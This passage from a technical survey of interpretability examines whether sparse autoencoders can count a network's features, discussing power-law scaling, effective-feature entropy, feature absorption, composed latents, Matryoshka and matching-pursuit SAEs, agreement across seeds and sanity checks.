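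A power law has no point at which the features run out. One might still hope to find the total in the constant term, but a simple model shows why this fails. Suppose there are m features, the dictionary learns the N most common ones, and the nth most common feature adds an error proportional to $n^{-1.22}$ if it is missing. The error from all the missing features is then proportional to

$$N^{-0.22} - m^{-0.22}$$

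The total number of features, m, affects only a constant, and noise in the activations adds another constant. For k = 128, a billion features with 20% noise would give almost exactly the same curve as infinitely many features with 18% noise, for every N up to a billion. Experiments with smaller dictionaries therefore can't distinguish the two cases.

The constant in the fitted law depends on k, so it isn't a fixed property of the network either. With 32 active latents it rises from 18% to 20%. Gao and colleagues suggest that it may reflect noise or structure other than sparse directions. Features that occupy curves or planes could also require many latents each, which would affect how the error falls with N.

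Comparing errors at different N also favours large dictionaries for a reason unrelated to features. Naming 100 active latents takes about 500 more bits with a dictionary of 34 million than with one of a million. The larger dictionary can encode more information about each vector, so some reduction in error is unsurprising. Gao and colleagues also found that larger models in the GPT-4 family needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error at a fixed k. This may be because the larger models have more features or because more of their features are active at once.

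### Effective features

A live count gives a latent that is active on one token in five million as much weight as one that is active on every other token. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, propose weighting latents by how much they are active. They add up each latent's values over many inputs and divide by the total for all latents. If $p_i$ is latent i's share, the number of effective features is

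$$F = e^{H}, \qquad H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

H is the Shannon entropy of the shares, which is highest when they are equal. Ecologists use the same formula to compute an effective number of species, so that a forest with one dominant tree species and a few rare ones doesn't count as very diverse. Bereska and colleagues then divide F by the number of neurons in the layer, d, and interpret a ratio above 1 as superposition.

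Suppose four latents have total activations of 8, 4, 2 and 2. Their shares are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, so

$$H = \left(\tfrac12\cdot 1 + \tfrac14\cdot 2 + \tfrac18\cdot 3 + \tfrac18\cdot 3\right)\ln 2 = 1.75\ln 2$$

and $F = 2^{1.75} \approx 3.36$. In a layer with two neurons, the ratio is 1.68. If the four latents had equal shares, F would be 4. With shares of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1%, it would be only 1.18.

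Bereska and colleagues tested the measure on 100 versions of the 2022 toy model, each with 20 features and five neurons. They trained an SAE with 40 latents on each version, and the resulting values had a correlation of 0.94 with reference values computed from the toy networks' own weights. This shows that F can rank toy networks by their degree of superposition, but the absolute counts could still be wrong.

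They also checked whether F depends on the dictionary size, N. For a network with 64 hidden neurons, they varied N from half to 16 times that number. F levelled off when the L1 coefficient was 0.1 or more, kept growing when it was 0.01, and collapsed when it was 10. The plateau is encouraging, but it depends on the L1 coefficient, which the researcher also chooses.

The weighting changes the count substantially in Pythia-70M, a small open language model. In one layer with 512 neurons, about 21,000 of the SAE's 32,768 latents were active at least once. Bereska and colleagues give F for this layer as 5,600 in one place and 10,000 in another, without explaining the difference. Both values are far below 21,000 and well above 512.

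### Effective features under adversarial training

Elhage and colleagues suggested that superposition makes networks vulnerable to adversarial examples, inputs with small changes designed to cause errors. If so, adversarial training, which includes such examples in the training data, should reduce superposition. Bereska and colleagues tested this prediction by training new SAEs on image classifiers that had received different amounts of adversarial training.

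F rose to as much as twice its original value in networks that had to distinguish only two classes. With ten classes it fell by up to 60%, especially in early layers. Whether F rose or fell also depended on the network's width. On handwritten digits, networks with eight hidden units lost effective features however many classes there were, while networks with 512 gained them even with ten classes. In ResNet-18, a deeper image classifier, F fell by up to half in early layers and grew up to fourfold in late ones.

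Bereska and colleagues conclude that during adversarial training, networks with spare capacity add defensive features, while networks without spare capacity discard some features. The results contradict a simple version of the hypothesis, in which adversarial training always reduces F. Their explanation is less certain, because F also rises if the same latents become more equally active. Several patterns also remain unexplained, including cases where moderate adversarial training raised F and stronger training lowered it.

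### Whether F counts channels

Bereska and colleagues interpret F as the smallest number of neurons that could carry the features without interference. Their best evidence comes from small transformers that reverse or sort short sequences. For reversal, F stayed near 12 as the researchers compressed the network's activations into fewer dimensions, until only about 12 dimensions remained. With any further compression, performance got worse and eventually collapsed. Sorting showed the same pattern at about 10.

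However, the interpretation fails for sparse features. By the earlier rank argument, a linear decoder needs four dimensions to read four independent features without interference, even if some of them rarely occur. But F is only 3.36 in the worked example and 1.18 when one latent has 97% of the activity. Bereska and colleagues say that a network with 1,000 interpretable features might need only 50 channels if most features are rarely active. With 50 channels, the 1,000 feature directions would have to overlap, which would cause some interference.

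Shannon's source coding theorem, which they cite, concerns the number of bits needed to encode symbols that arrive one at a time. Two on-off neurons are enough to identify which of four equally common latents are active if exactly one is active on each input, but not if the latents can be active in any combination. The shares $p_i$ are the same in both cases, so F is 4 in both.

F also ignores the latents' directions. Suppose the four latents in the worked example belong to a layer with four neurons, but their directions all lie in one plane. Some of the directions must overlap, yet the ratio of F to neurons is 0.84, which means no superposition under the proposed definition. A ratio above 1 does imply overlap, because F can't exceed the number of live latents, so the layer must have more live latents than dimensions.

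Bereska and colleagues sensibly recommend using F to compare networks measured with identical SAE settings, not as an absolute count. But identical settings don't guarantee a fair comparison. Feature splitting can divide the most active latent in the worked example into two equally active ones, which raises F from 3.36 to 4.76 although the network is the same. Part of a difference in F between two networks may therefore come from how finely the SAEs divided their features.

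## Broad and narrow features

Every text about a dog is also about an animal. When one feature implies another in this way, the two form a hierarchy, with the broad feature ("animal") as the parent and the narrow one ("dog") as the child. Hierarchies make features harder to count because SAEs are trained to use few latents at a time, and an SAE can use one latent instead of two by representing a parent and child together. An SAE may therefore reconstruct activations perfectly with latents that don't match the network's features.

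### Why sparsity favours the narrow latent

Suppose a network stores "animal" along a direction $a_1$, and the fact that the animal is a dog along $a_2$. Both directions have length 1 and are at right angles. An SAE with two latents can learn these two directions. It can instead learn $a_1$ and $a_1 + a_2$, so that the dog latent also supplies the animal direction and the animal latent stays off when the animal is a dog. The animal latent stays off if its reading weights are $a_1 - a_2$, because a dog input, $a_1 + a_2$, then gives 1 − 1 = 0.

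| Input | Share of inputs | Activation vector | Separate solution: active latents | Absorbed solution: active latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No animal | 75% | 0 | none | none |
| Another animal | 20% | $a_1$ | animal | animal |
| Dog | 5% | $a_1 + a_2$ | animal, dog | dog |
| Average number active | | | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Reconstruction error | | | 0 | 0 |

This saving doesn't require a surplus latent like the one in the previous section, because "dog" never occurs without "animal".

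Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, prove that an L1 penalty favours the absorbed solution. They consider a range of solutions in which the dog latent has direction $a_2 + \delta a_1$ and the animal latent has value $1 - \delta$ on dogs. All of them reconstruct the input exactly, but the total latent value on a dog input falls from 2 to 1 as δ rises from 0 to 1. This slightly exaggerates the saving because it ignores the growing length of the dog latent's direction. If the penalty takes length into account, as in the previous section, a dog input costs

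$$(1-\delta) + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}$$

which still falls all the way from 2 to about 1.41.

Chanin and colleagues also showed that SAEs learn this solution in training. An SAE trained on four independent features recovered all four. When they changed the data so that one feature (the child) occurred only with another (the parent), the SAE absorbed the parent into the child and left the other two features intact. Absorption was partial when the parent's strength varied, or when the child occurred without the parent 5% of the time. In both cases, the parent latent stayed active alongside the child, but more weakly than it should have.

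### Spelling experiments

To look for the same thing in language models, Chanin and colleagues used spelling because it provides a hierarchy with known answers. For example, the token "short" implies "starts with S". They prompted Gemma-2-2B with examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word, and recorded the activation vector at that word. They then compared linear probes for each letter with latents from Gemma Scope, a collection of SAEs that DeepMind trained on the model. Each SAE had about 16,000 or 65,000 latents.

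No SAE had latents that identified first letters as well as the probes did. In one SAE, a latent that seemed to stand for "starts with S" scored 0.81 on F1, a measure that combines false alarms and misses and equals 1 for a perfect classifier. It was active on most words beginning with S but not on "short", where a latent for that word was active instead. The "short" latent's direction had a cosine of 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of the main latent's, but it was about five times as active on "short" as the main latent was on other words, so it contributed a similar amount of the S direction.

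Two interventions showed that this contribution mattered. Setting the "short" latent to zero affected the model's spelling answer far more than zeroing any other latent. After the researchers removed the S component from the latent's direction, zeroing the latent no longer had a significant effect. The model still used the "starts with S" property on this word even though the latent for that property was off.

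To estimate how common this is, they used the following procedure:

1. Find the latents that together best identify a letter. If an additional latent raises F1 by more than 0.03, count it as part of a split.
2. Collect words that the probe classifies correctly but on which none of these latents is active.
3. Estimate how zeroing each active latent would affect the spelling answer. Count an absorption if one latent has a much larger effect than the rest and its direction has some component along the probe.
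4. Divide the number of absorptions by the number of words the probe classifies correctly.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, and more of it in SAEs with larger dictionaries or fewer active latents. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) reports similar measurements on an SAE with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 40. Its absorption rate was 0.49, and it used three latents per letter on average.

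The measure undercounts absorption because it misses cases where the parent latent is weakly active or several latents share the absorption. But first letters are an extreme hierarchy, with 26 parents and thousands of frequent children. The experiments are strong evidence that absorption happens in language models, but the rate of 0.49 for letters doesn't imply that an animal latent misses half of all animal mentions.

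### Effects on the count

In feature splitting, several narrower latents in a larger SAE replace one latent of a smaller SAE. For instance, Chanin and colleagues found one latent for words starting with a lowercase "l" and another for words starting with a capital "L". If the network has only one feature for the letter, the count is one too high. In feature absorption, by contrast, the broad latent remains but stops activating in cases that a narrower latent covers. The number of latents can then be correct even though one of them no longer matches its feature.

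Absorption can turn into complete splitting as the dictionary grows. Bussmann and colleagues trained SAEs of several sizes on a small model of children's stories. With 300 latents, one of them was active on "she", "girl" and female names. With 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent skipped "Lily" and "Sue", which now had their own. Suppose a network has a feature for "animal" and features for ten kinds of animal. If each of the ten narrow latents absorbs the parent and no text mentions an animal of any other kind, the animal latent is never active and counts as dead. The live count is then ten when the network has eleven features. (One theory predicts that such lost parents return in still larger SAEs, which the next section takes up.)

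### Composed latents

A latent can also combine features when neither implies the other. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network with features for three colours and three shapes. Six latents are enough to represent them, with two active for each coloured shape. A larger SAE can instead learn nine latents, such as "red triangle", and use only one at a time. With 100 colours and 100 shapes, separate latents would number 200 and combined latents 10,000.

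In *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024) tested whether training tends to produce such combinations. They trained the 2022 toy model on inputs that always combined one feature from each of two pairs, like two colours and two shapes, and then trained SAEs on its two-dimensional activations. The toy model stored each pair of features in opposite directions along its own axis. The SAEs mostly learned the diagonals, which represent the four combinations. Varying the learning rate and the L1 coefficient over a hundredfold range didn't reliably prevent this.

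Anders and colleagues acknowledge that when features always occur in pairs, one could argue that the pairs are the natural units. They therefore trained other SAEs on data in which 75% of inputs contained only one feature. More of these SAEs found the true features, but many still did not.

The L1 penalty alone doesn't seem to explain those failures. Suppose the feature values vary independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Reconstructing a pair exactly takes an average total latent value of 1 with separate latents and 0.94 with composed latents. For a single feature, the totals are 0.5 and 0.71. If three quarters of the inputs have one feature and the rest have a pair, the separate latents have a lower average total, 0.63 against 0.77, and so a lower L1 penalty. The SAEs that kept composed latents had probably converged to a worse solution than training could have found.

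The latents in this toy model point in the wrong directions, but the count doesn't change because there are four features and four combinations. Anders and colleagues expect SAEs to recover the true features more often when there are many more combinations, because each combination is then rare. A dictionary large enough to include the common combinations could still inflate a count considerably.

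### Taking latents apart

Researchers don't have a list of a language model's true features, so they can't directly check whether its SAE latents are composed. Leask and colleagues instead trained a meta-SAE on the latent directions of one SAE to rebuild each of them from a few directions in a smaller dictionary. A latent for Einstein, for example, decomposed into parts for "scientist", "Germany" and "prominent figures", among others. Many of the parts resembled latents from smaller SAEs. Leask and colleagues also found latents in larger SAEs whose directions were close to those of several latents in a smaller one, as expected if the larger SAE had combined them.

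Bussmann and colleagues measured how much of the variance in an SAE's directions such parts explain. Their meta-SAE had a quarter as many latents as the SAE it decomposed, used four of them per direction on average and explained 55% of the variance. Copying a quarter of the directions exactly would explain 25%, so the 30 percentage points above that are better evidence of shared parts than the full 55%. The other 45% is unexplained, so the Einstein latent, for example, may contain something specific to Einstein that these parts don't capture.

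A decomposition like this doesn't show whether the network represents Einstein by adding several features together or the SAE merged separate features to keep fewer latents active. Some composed latents could also be genuine features. For example, a network that processes text about a red triangle and a blue square needs to record which colour belongs to which shape, and features for the combinations are one way to do that.

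### The geometry of categories

If networks organise concepts hierarchically, the arrangement of their directions might show it. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (2024), Kiho Park, Yo Joong Choe and colleagues reported that the vector for a broad concept was at right angles to the difference between that vector and the vector for a narrower concept. In the dog example, the vector for an animal is $a_1$ and the vector for a dog is $a_1 + a_2$, so their difference is $a_2$, which is at right angles to $a_1$. They also reported that the narrower concepts in a category formed a simplex (a triangle, a tetrahedron or the equivalent shape in another number of dimensions). Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, cites this work as support for treating hierarchy as the realistic case.

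However, unrelated concepts can produce the same geometry. Take c concepts whose directions $v_i$ have length 1 and are all at right angles, and let m be their average. The inner product of each $v_i$ with m is 1/c, and so is the inner product of m with itself. Therefore

$$\langle v_i - m,\; m\rangle = \frac{1}{c} - \frac{1}{c} = 0$$

The distance between any two of the directions is $\sqrt2$, so they also form a regular simplex. A researcher who estimated a parent's vector as the average of its children's vectors would find orthogonal differences and a simplex even for ten unrelated words.

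The length of the average is more informative. For ten unrelated directions it is $1/\sqrt{10} \approx 0.32$, and a much greater length would show that the concepts share a direction. But that shared direction might be a by-product of similar words having similar vectors, and the network might never use it as a feature. Whether two directions are at right angles also depends on the choice of coordinates, as Yao and colleagues pointed out.

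### Nested dictionaries

SAEs can be trained to preserve broad features. Bussmann and colleagues developed Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, which do this by training several dictionaries at once. The smallest dictionary contains the first few latents, and each larger one contains all of the previous latents and some new ones. If $\hat h^{(n)}$ is the reconstruction from the first n latents, training minimises the sum of the errors for a chosen list of sizes:

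$$\sum_{n} |h - \hat h^{(n)}|^2$$

Suppose the smallest dictionary in the dog example contains only the animal latent. If this latent is off when there is a dog, the dictionary outputs zero and has a squared error of 2. If the latent is on with value 1, the error is 1. Absorption now raises the error on every dog input, which outweighs the benefit of activating fewer latents unless the sparsity penalty is very strong.

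The method can introduce a different distortion. With only one latent, the best direction for the inputs in the example lies about 13 degrees from $a_1$ toward $a_2$, because a tilted animal latent also covers part of "dog". The larger dictionaries push this latent back toward the correct direction. When Bussmann and colleagues tested the method on 20 synthetic features arranged in a tree, the latents came close to the true directions, but a small overlap remained.

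They also trained Matryoshka SAEs on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, using five nested dictionaries with between 2,048 and 65,536 latents. The comparison below is with a standard SAE that uses BatchTopK, a variant of TopK that fixes the average number of active latents instead of the number for each input. Both have an L0 of 40.

| Measure | Standard SAE | Matryoshka SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate for first letters | 0.49 | 0.05 |
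| Latents per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

Training took about 50% longer. In a separate comparison, meta-SAEs explained 42% of the variance in the Matryoshka directions, compared with 55% in the standard SAE's, which suggests less composition. The method also improved performance on tasks such as removing one concept without affecting others.

These improvements are large and the loss of accuracy is small, but they don't show that the count is more correct. Bussmann and colleagues also tested SAEs on models that play chess and Othello, for which researchers can list many of the relevant board features in advance. Matryoshka SAEs matched these features about as well as other SAEs, and somewhat less well when many latents were active. The researchers attribute the drop to the chess model's small width of 512.

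Researchers also choose the number of levels. With ten nested dictionaries instead of five, absorption fell slightly, but reconstructed activations preserved the language model's performance less well. With three, the opposite happened. A division between broad and narrow latents may therefore partly reflect the dictionary sizes used in training.

Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, note that Matryoshka latents can still be redundant or composed, and can change from one training run to the next. To find a more stable set, they trained an SAE with 65,000 latents, kept the broad latents that most affected the language model's predictions, and restarted training with the reading weights of those latents fixed. After seven rounds, 197 latents had been selected in both of the last two. These latents are a useful core for training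 further SAEs, but 197 is not a count of the model's broad features. Because the procedure carries the selected reading weights forward, selecting a latent again is much weaker evidence than finding it again independently would be.

### Choosing latents in sequence

Matching pursuit is another way to handle hierarchies. A standard SAE computes all its latent values from the activation vector at once. A matching-pursuit SAE selects the latent whose direction best matches the vector, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats this on what remains. Each selection depends on the earlier ones, so a broad latent can account for part of the vector before narrower latents add detail.

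Costa, Fel and colleagues compared this method with Matryoshka and BatchTopK SAEs on synthetic hierarchies in *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025). According to Plascencia, they showed that the method captured hierarchical structure that standard SAEs missed. Matching pursuit can still produce absorption. If the dictionary contains a latent of length 1 along $a_1 + a_2$, that latent matches a dog input better than either separate direction does, and the procedure stops after one step with no error. Whether the dictionary contains such a latent depends on training. The method is also slower, because a simple implementation must compare the remaining vector with the whole dictionary at every step. With 40 active latents, it makes 40 of these comparisons instead of the one a standard SAE needs.

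### Hierarchies with known features

Plascencia tested standard SAEs on a larger synthetic hierarchy, following a protocol from a research agenda by the mathematician Lionel Levine. The aim was to find out how the penalty, the dictionary size and the fraction of nested features affect how often an SAE recovers the true features or merges them.

The data had 256 features with random directions in 64 dimensions. Each feature was active on one input in 32 with a value between 1 and 2. The features formed 128 pairs, and in a chosen fraction of pairs one feature could be active only if the other was, which reduced the dependent feature's frequency to one input in 1,024. Recovery counted as full if every feature had its own latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95. A latent counted as a merge if it closely matched a combination of two features but neither feature alone, as the absorbed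 dog latent would.

None of the 200 SAEs trained under the exact protocol recovered all the features, and none merged a pair. They covered only ten of the 165 planned settings. Another 3,300 SAEs, trained with a faster and more common optimisation method, covered all 165 with the same result. Full recovery was impossible for 1,100 of these SAEs because their dictionaries had only 128 latents. In the best setting under the exact protocol, an average of 3.6% of features had a matching latent. But reconstruction was nearly perfect, and doubling the training time in one setting made no meaningful difference.

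This result doesn't contradict the evidence for absorption, because the latents were active far too often for the SAEs to be sparse. In the ten main settings, an average input activated between 75 and 123 latents, more than the 64 dimensions of the vector they were reconstructing, so good reconstruction didn't require finding the true features. With no nested pairs, about eight features were active at once, and the typical interference in a simple linear reading was about 0.54, so even with the correct directions, a single linear map and ReLU could not easily have read the features accurately.

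The nested features were also so rare that merging them would have saved little, since the benefit of absorption is proportional to how often the child feature occurs. Plascencia notes that nesting and rarity changed together, so the small effect is hard to interpret. Plascencia also suggests that the high number of active features and the plain L1 penalty may explain why earlier toy experiments did better.

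The study still gives reason for caution about feature counts. In nine of the ten main settings, the dictionary had 256 latents, the same as the true number of features, so a count of live latents could have been right while almost none of them matched a feature.

### One feature, several or a tree

Suppose an SAE has ten latents, each for a different kind of animal. How many features they represent depends on how the network uses their directions. If replacing any of the ten with their common direction left the network's behaviour unchanged, it would make sense to count one feature that the SAE had split. If the network used each kind's direction separately and never used a common direction, there would be ten features. If it used both the common direction and the differences between kinds, the best description would be a tree with one parent and ten children. The experiments on "short"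 are evidence for a tree, because the S component of that word's latent by itself affected spelling.

*Tree SAE* (Cao and colleagues, 2026) argues that patterns of activity are not enough to establish a tree, because a narrow latent may be active only when a broad one is, without the two having related meanings. For example, if all the recipes in a collection happened to be in French, a latent for recipes would be active only when the latent for French was. The paper therefore adds a condition on how the latents contribute to reconstruction.

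Reconstruction error may also fail to show whether a network stores a broad feature separately from narrow ones. Suppose there are ten animals, and let p be the parent direction and $u_i$ the extra direction for animal i. Every text about animal i gives the vector $p + u_i$, which an SAE can rebuild from two latents or from a single latent with direction $v_i = p + u_i$. Texts about an unspecified animal give p alone, which the single-latent dictionary can rebuild with an eleventh latent for "animal of no particular kind". Both dictionaries then have eleven latents and no error, and a sparsity penalty selects the one with fewer active latents, whether or not it matches the network. The uniqueness theorem of Peng, Kleinberg and Garg doesn't apply here because it requires inputs with every combination of features, and in a hierarchy "dog" never occurs without "animal".

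Texts that mention both a dog and a cat could help distinguish the two descriptions. If the network adds the parent direction only once, the vector is $p + u_{\text{dog}} + u_{\text{cat}}$, while the two single-animal latents add up to $2p + u_{\text{dog}} + u_{\text{cat}}$, so the tree gives a better reconstruction. But if the network represents "animal" more strongly when a text mentions two animals, the two descriptions fit equally well again. In that case, only changing $p$ inside the network and observing the effect could reveal whether $p$ has a separate role.

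## Whether repeated counts agree

If a layer stores a definite set of features, repeated attempts to list them should give roughly the same list. Testing this requires comparing the latents themselves, not just how many there are, because two SAEs of the same size can have quite different latents.

### Changing only the random seed

SAE training starts from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on one layer of Pythia-160M, a small open language model. Both had 32,768 latents and saw the same eight billion tokens in the same order, so only the seed differed. Latents have no natural order, so Paulo and Belrose paired them up as follows:

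1. Pair each latent in one SAE with a different latent in the other, making the average cosine between paired directions as high as possible.
2. Do the same for the latents' reading weights.
3. Count a latent as shared if both pairings give it the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7 each time.

Only 42% of the latents were shared. The threshold, a cosine of 0.7, is fairly lenient, since it allows vectors to be about 45 degrees apart. But such matches would hardly ever happen by chance. Among 32,768 random directions in this layer, the one closest to a given latent would usually have a cosine below 0.2 with it.

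Some latents turn up in most SAE training runs and many others turn up in hardly any, which doesn't fit the idea that each SAE finds a random sample of equally easy-to-find features. Under that idea, an overlap of 42% would imply a pool of about 78,000 features, by the same reasoning that ecologists use to estimate a fish population from the share of marked fish in a second catch. But when Paulo and Belrose trained seven more SAEs, about 35% of latents were missing from all eight other runs. If every latent had an independent 42% chance of appearing in each other run, only about 1% would be missing from all eight. Together, the nine SAEs had over 100,000 latents that appeared in only one run. The share of such latents fell slowly as Paulo and Belrose added runs, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero.

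The overlap was smaller for larger dictionaries and for SAEs with more active latents, and it grew with longer training. Only 30% of latents were shared between SAEs with 131,072 latents trained on Llama 3 8B. SAEs trained with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs, and earlier studies of smaller L1 dictionaries on GPT-2 had reported over 90% agreement. Large dictionaries overlap least, but they are needed to find rare features.

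Many unshared latents still had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 out of 1, although its partner in the other SAE pointed in an almost unrelated direction. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up activations, but that researchers shouldn't treat its latents as a complete list of the model's features. Alternatively, the layer may have more features than the dictionary has room for, and each run may find a different selection of the rare ones. The rarest latents were the least likely to be shared, which fits this explanation. But some unshared latents were active very often, and a shortage of room doesn't easily explain those.

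### The wrong number of active latents

Agreement between runs would not prove that they had found the right features, because a setting they share can cause the same error in each. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) shows that L0 is such a setting.

Suppose two features have directions $a_1$ and $a_2$ of length 1, at right angles, and an SAE may use only one latent per input. When both features are active with value 1, an SAE with the correct latents can represent only one of them, and its squared error is 1. Now tilt the first latent by an angle θ towards $a_2$. The error on these joint inputs falls to $1 - \sin 2\theta$, while inputs with only the first feature acquire an error of $\sin^2\theta$. For a small θ, the saving is about 2θ and the cost about θ², so some tilt always pays. If joint inputs have frequency q and inputs with the first feature alone have frequency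 r, the best angle satisfies

$$\tan 2\theta = \frac{2q}{r}$$

It is about 6 degrees if q is a tenth of r, and 32 degrees if they are equal.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested this in a toy model with 50 features, whose directions were at right angles in 100 dimensions. Some features tended to occur together and others tended to exclude each other. On average 11 were active, so the true L0 was 11. SAEs with 50 latents gave the following results:

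| L0 of the SAE | Latents |
|---|---|
| 5 | every latent mixed several features |
| 11 | all 50 features recovered |
| 18 | many latents correct, others mixed |

The SAE with an L0 of 5 had a mean squared error of 2.73. An SAE built from the true features and held to the same L0 had an error of 4.88, so choosing between them by reconstruction error would have meant rejecting the correct one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that when L0 is too low, training moves an SAE away from the correct latents even if it starts with them. Raising L0 to 11 later in training didn't fully correct the latents. Starting with an L0 of 20 and lowering it to 11 worked well.

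Researchers don't know the true L0 of a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose estimating it by finding the L0 at which the latents' directions overlap least, because latents that mix the same features overlap. This method found the correct L0 in the toy model. In Gemma-2-2B, it gave an L0 at which latents were also best at identifying known concepts, and most SAEs in common use had a lower L0. The method could give the wrong L0 if the true directions themselves overlap, as those for "Christmas" and "December" did in the word co-occurrence experiments.

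Since the mixing depends on which features occur together, SAEs with different seeds could easily mix the same features and agree with one another.

### Good scores from constrained SAEs

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, found that SAEs can miss most features even with the correct N and L0. They generated data from 3,200 features with random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When all the features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them, but a BatchTopK SAE recovered only three features while explaining about 67% of the variance. When some features were far more common than others, TopK recovered 43%, and the three other architectures recovered 7–9%. The recovered features were almost all among the most common.

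This test was demanding because, by Barin-Pacela and colleagues' simulation estimate for sparse search, reading 20 active features out of 3,200 takes about 200 dimensions even when the directions are known. However, TopK succeeded when the features were equally common, which shows that the directions could be learned. Cui, Zhang and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* that standard SAEs generally recover the true features only if those features are extremely sparse.

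Nobody knows the true features of real activations, so Korznikov and colleagues tested how well an SAE scores when it can't learn properly. They trained three groups of SAEs with 73,728 latents on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B. In the first group, the latents' directions stayed fixed at random values. In the second, each direction could move but had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. In the third, the reading weights stayed random. The editing test in the table replaces some latent values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" and checks whether the model's answer about the country changes while its answers about other facts, such as the language, stay the same.

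| SAE | Variance explained | Editing score |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72–0.74 |
| Directions kept near random start | 0.79 | up to 0.78 |
| Random directions | 0.58 | 0.57–0.62 |
| Random reading weights | 0.60 | 0.63 |

The variance figures are for JumpReLU SAEs, which learn an activation threshold for each latent, and the editing scores are for BatchTopK SAEs. On a test of how well a written description predicts when a latent is active, where guessing would score 0.5, SAEs whose directions stayed near their random starting values scored 0.87 and fully trained SAEs scored 0.90.

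These results show that good scores are weak evidence that an SAE has found a model's features. But the SAEs that came closest to fully trained ones were much less random than they sound. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can have a component of 0.6 along any direction perpendicular to that starting point. The typical overlap between random directions in this layer is only about 0.02, so training can still change these directions substantially. The SAEs with entirely random directions did noticeably worse on reconstruction and editing.

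Comparing seeds would also distinguish the constrained SAEs from fully trained ones. If two constrained SAEs start from unrelated random directions and each moves a latent as far as it can towards the same feature, the cosine between the two latents would be only about 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, well below the matching threshold. So the 42% agreement that Paulo and Belrose found, though low, shows that fully trained SAEs learn something these scores do not detect.

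Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomized the language model instead of the SAE. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, they trained SAEs on Pythia models with random weights. In many settings, the latents' descriptions and the reconstructions scored about as well as they did for trained models. This can happen because even an untrained transformer gives different words different activation vectors, so a latent can respond to a single word and have an accurate description. Heap and colleagues recommend also measuring how abstract the latents are.

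### What the latents leave out

SAEs also leave part of each activation vector unexplained. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, call this part dark matter and ask whether it is just noise. They split an SAE's error into a part that a linear function of the activation vector can predict and a remainder:

$$h - \hat h = Bh + c + e$$

Here B and c are fitted to data, and e is the nonlinear error. The linear part accounted for about half of the error. A linear function could also predict over 90% of the variation in the error's length. Larger SAEs mostly had high error on the same contexts as smaller ones.

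The error is therefore far from random, but a predictable error doesn't have to contain missing features. An SAE that returned every vector h at 90% of its proper length would miss no features, yet its error would be h/10, which is perfectly linear in h. If rare features explained all of the error, larger dictionaries should fix many of the difficult contexts by adding latents for those features. They mostly don't, which suggests that at least part of the error has another cause.

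Engels and colleagues think the nonlinear part of the SAE's error may differ in kind from the linear part. Replacing the SAE's single encoding step with a more careful search for latent values reduced the nonlinear part only very slightly, so poorly chosen latent values are probably not the main cause. Predicting it from an earlier layer's latents reduced it more. A count of latents covers only the part of the activations that the SAE reconstructs, and nobody knows how many more features, if any, are in the rest.

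### Estimating false discoveries

If a researcher tests thousands of latents for a connection with some property, many will appear connected by chance. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, addresses this with knockoffs, a statistical method that adds an artificial copy of each variable. The copies have the same correlations with one another as the originals do, but contain no information about the property that the originals lack.

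Enkhbayar took 512 of the most active latents from an SAE on Pythia-70M and looked for those that help predict whether a film review is positive:

1. Record the latents' values on 4,096 review sentences and generate a knockoff for each latent.
2. Fit one classifier to all 1,024 variables, with a penalty that drives unneeded weights to zero.
3. For latent i, let $W_i$ be the size of its weight minus the size of its knockoff's weight.
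4. Find the smallest threshold t that satisfies the condition below, and select every latent with $W_i \geq t$.

$$\frac{1 + \text{number of latents with } W_i \leq -t}{\text{number of latents with } W_i \geq t} \leq 0.1$$

For a latent that adds nothing, $W_i$ is as likely to be negative as positive, so the number of large negative values estimates how many large positive values are due to chance. The method selected 129 latents, and on average no more than 10% of such a selection should be false discoveries. This guarantee holds only if the knockoffs accurately imitate the latents. Enkhbayar generated them from a normal distribution, which poorly imitates values that are often exactly zero.

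Enkhbayar interprets the result as showing that about 25% of these latents carry real signal and the rest are noise or spurious correlations. The first claim is reasonable if "signal" means information about sentiment. But a latent that detects French or quotation marks could correspond to a real feature without helping the classifier identify positive reviews. The method can also miss relevant latents, especially when several carry the same information. It is a sensible way to choose latents for one task, but it can't estimate what fraction of a dictionary corresponds to real features.

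### The case for a fixed set

Peng and colleagues, whose uniqueness theorem came up earlier, argue that SAEs disagree because they are incomplete. Their postulate is that $h = Az$ holds exactly, with at most k features active per input, no negative feature values and directions of length 1. For some fixed γ above zero, every list v with at most 2k nonzero entries must also satisfy

$$|Av| \geq \gamma |v|$$

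This is half of the restricted isometry property described earlier.

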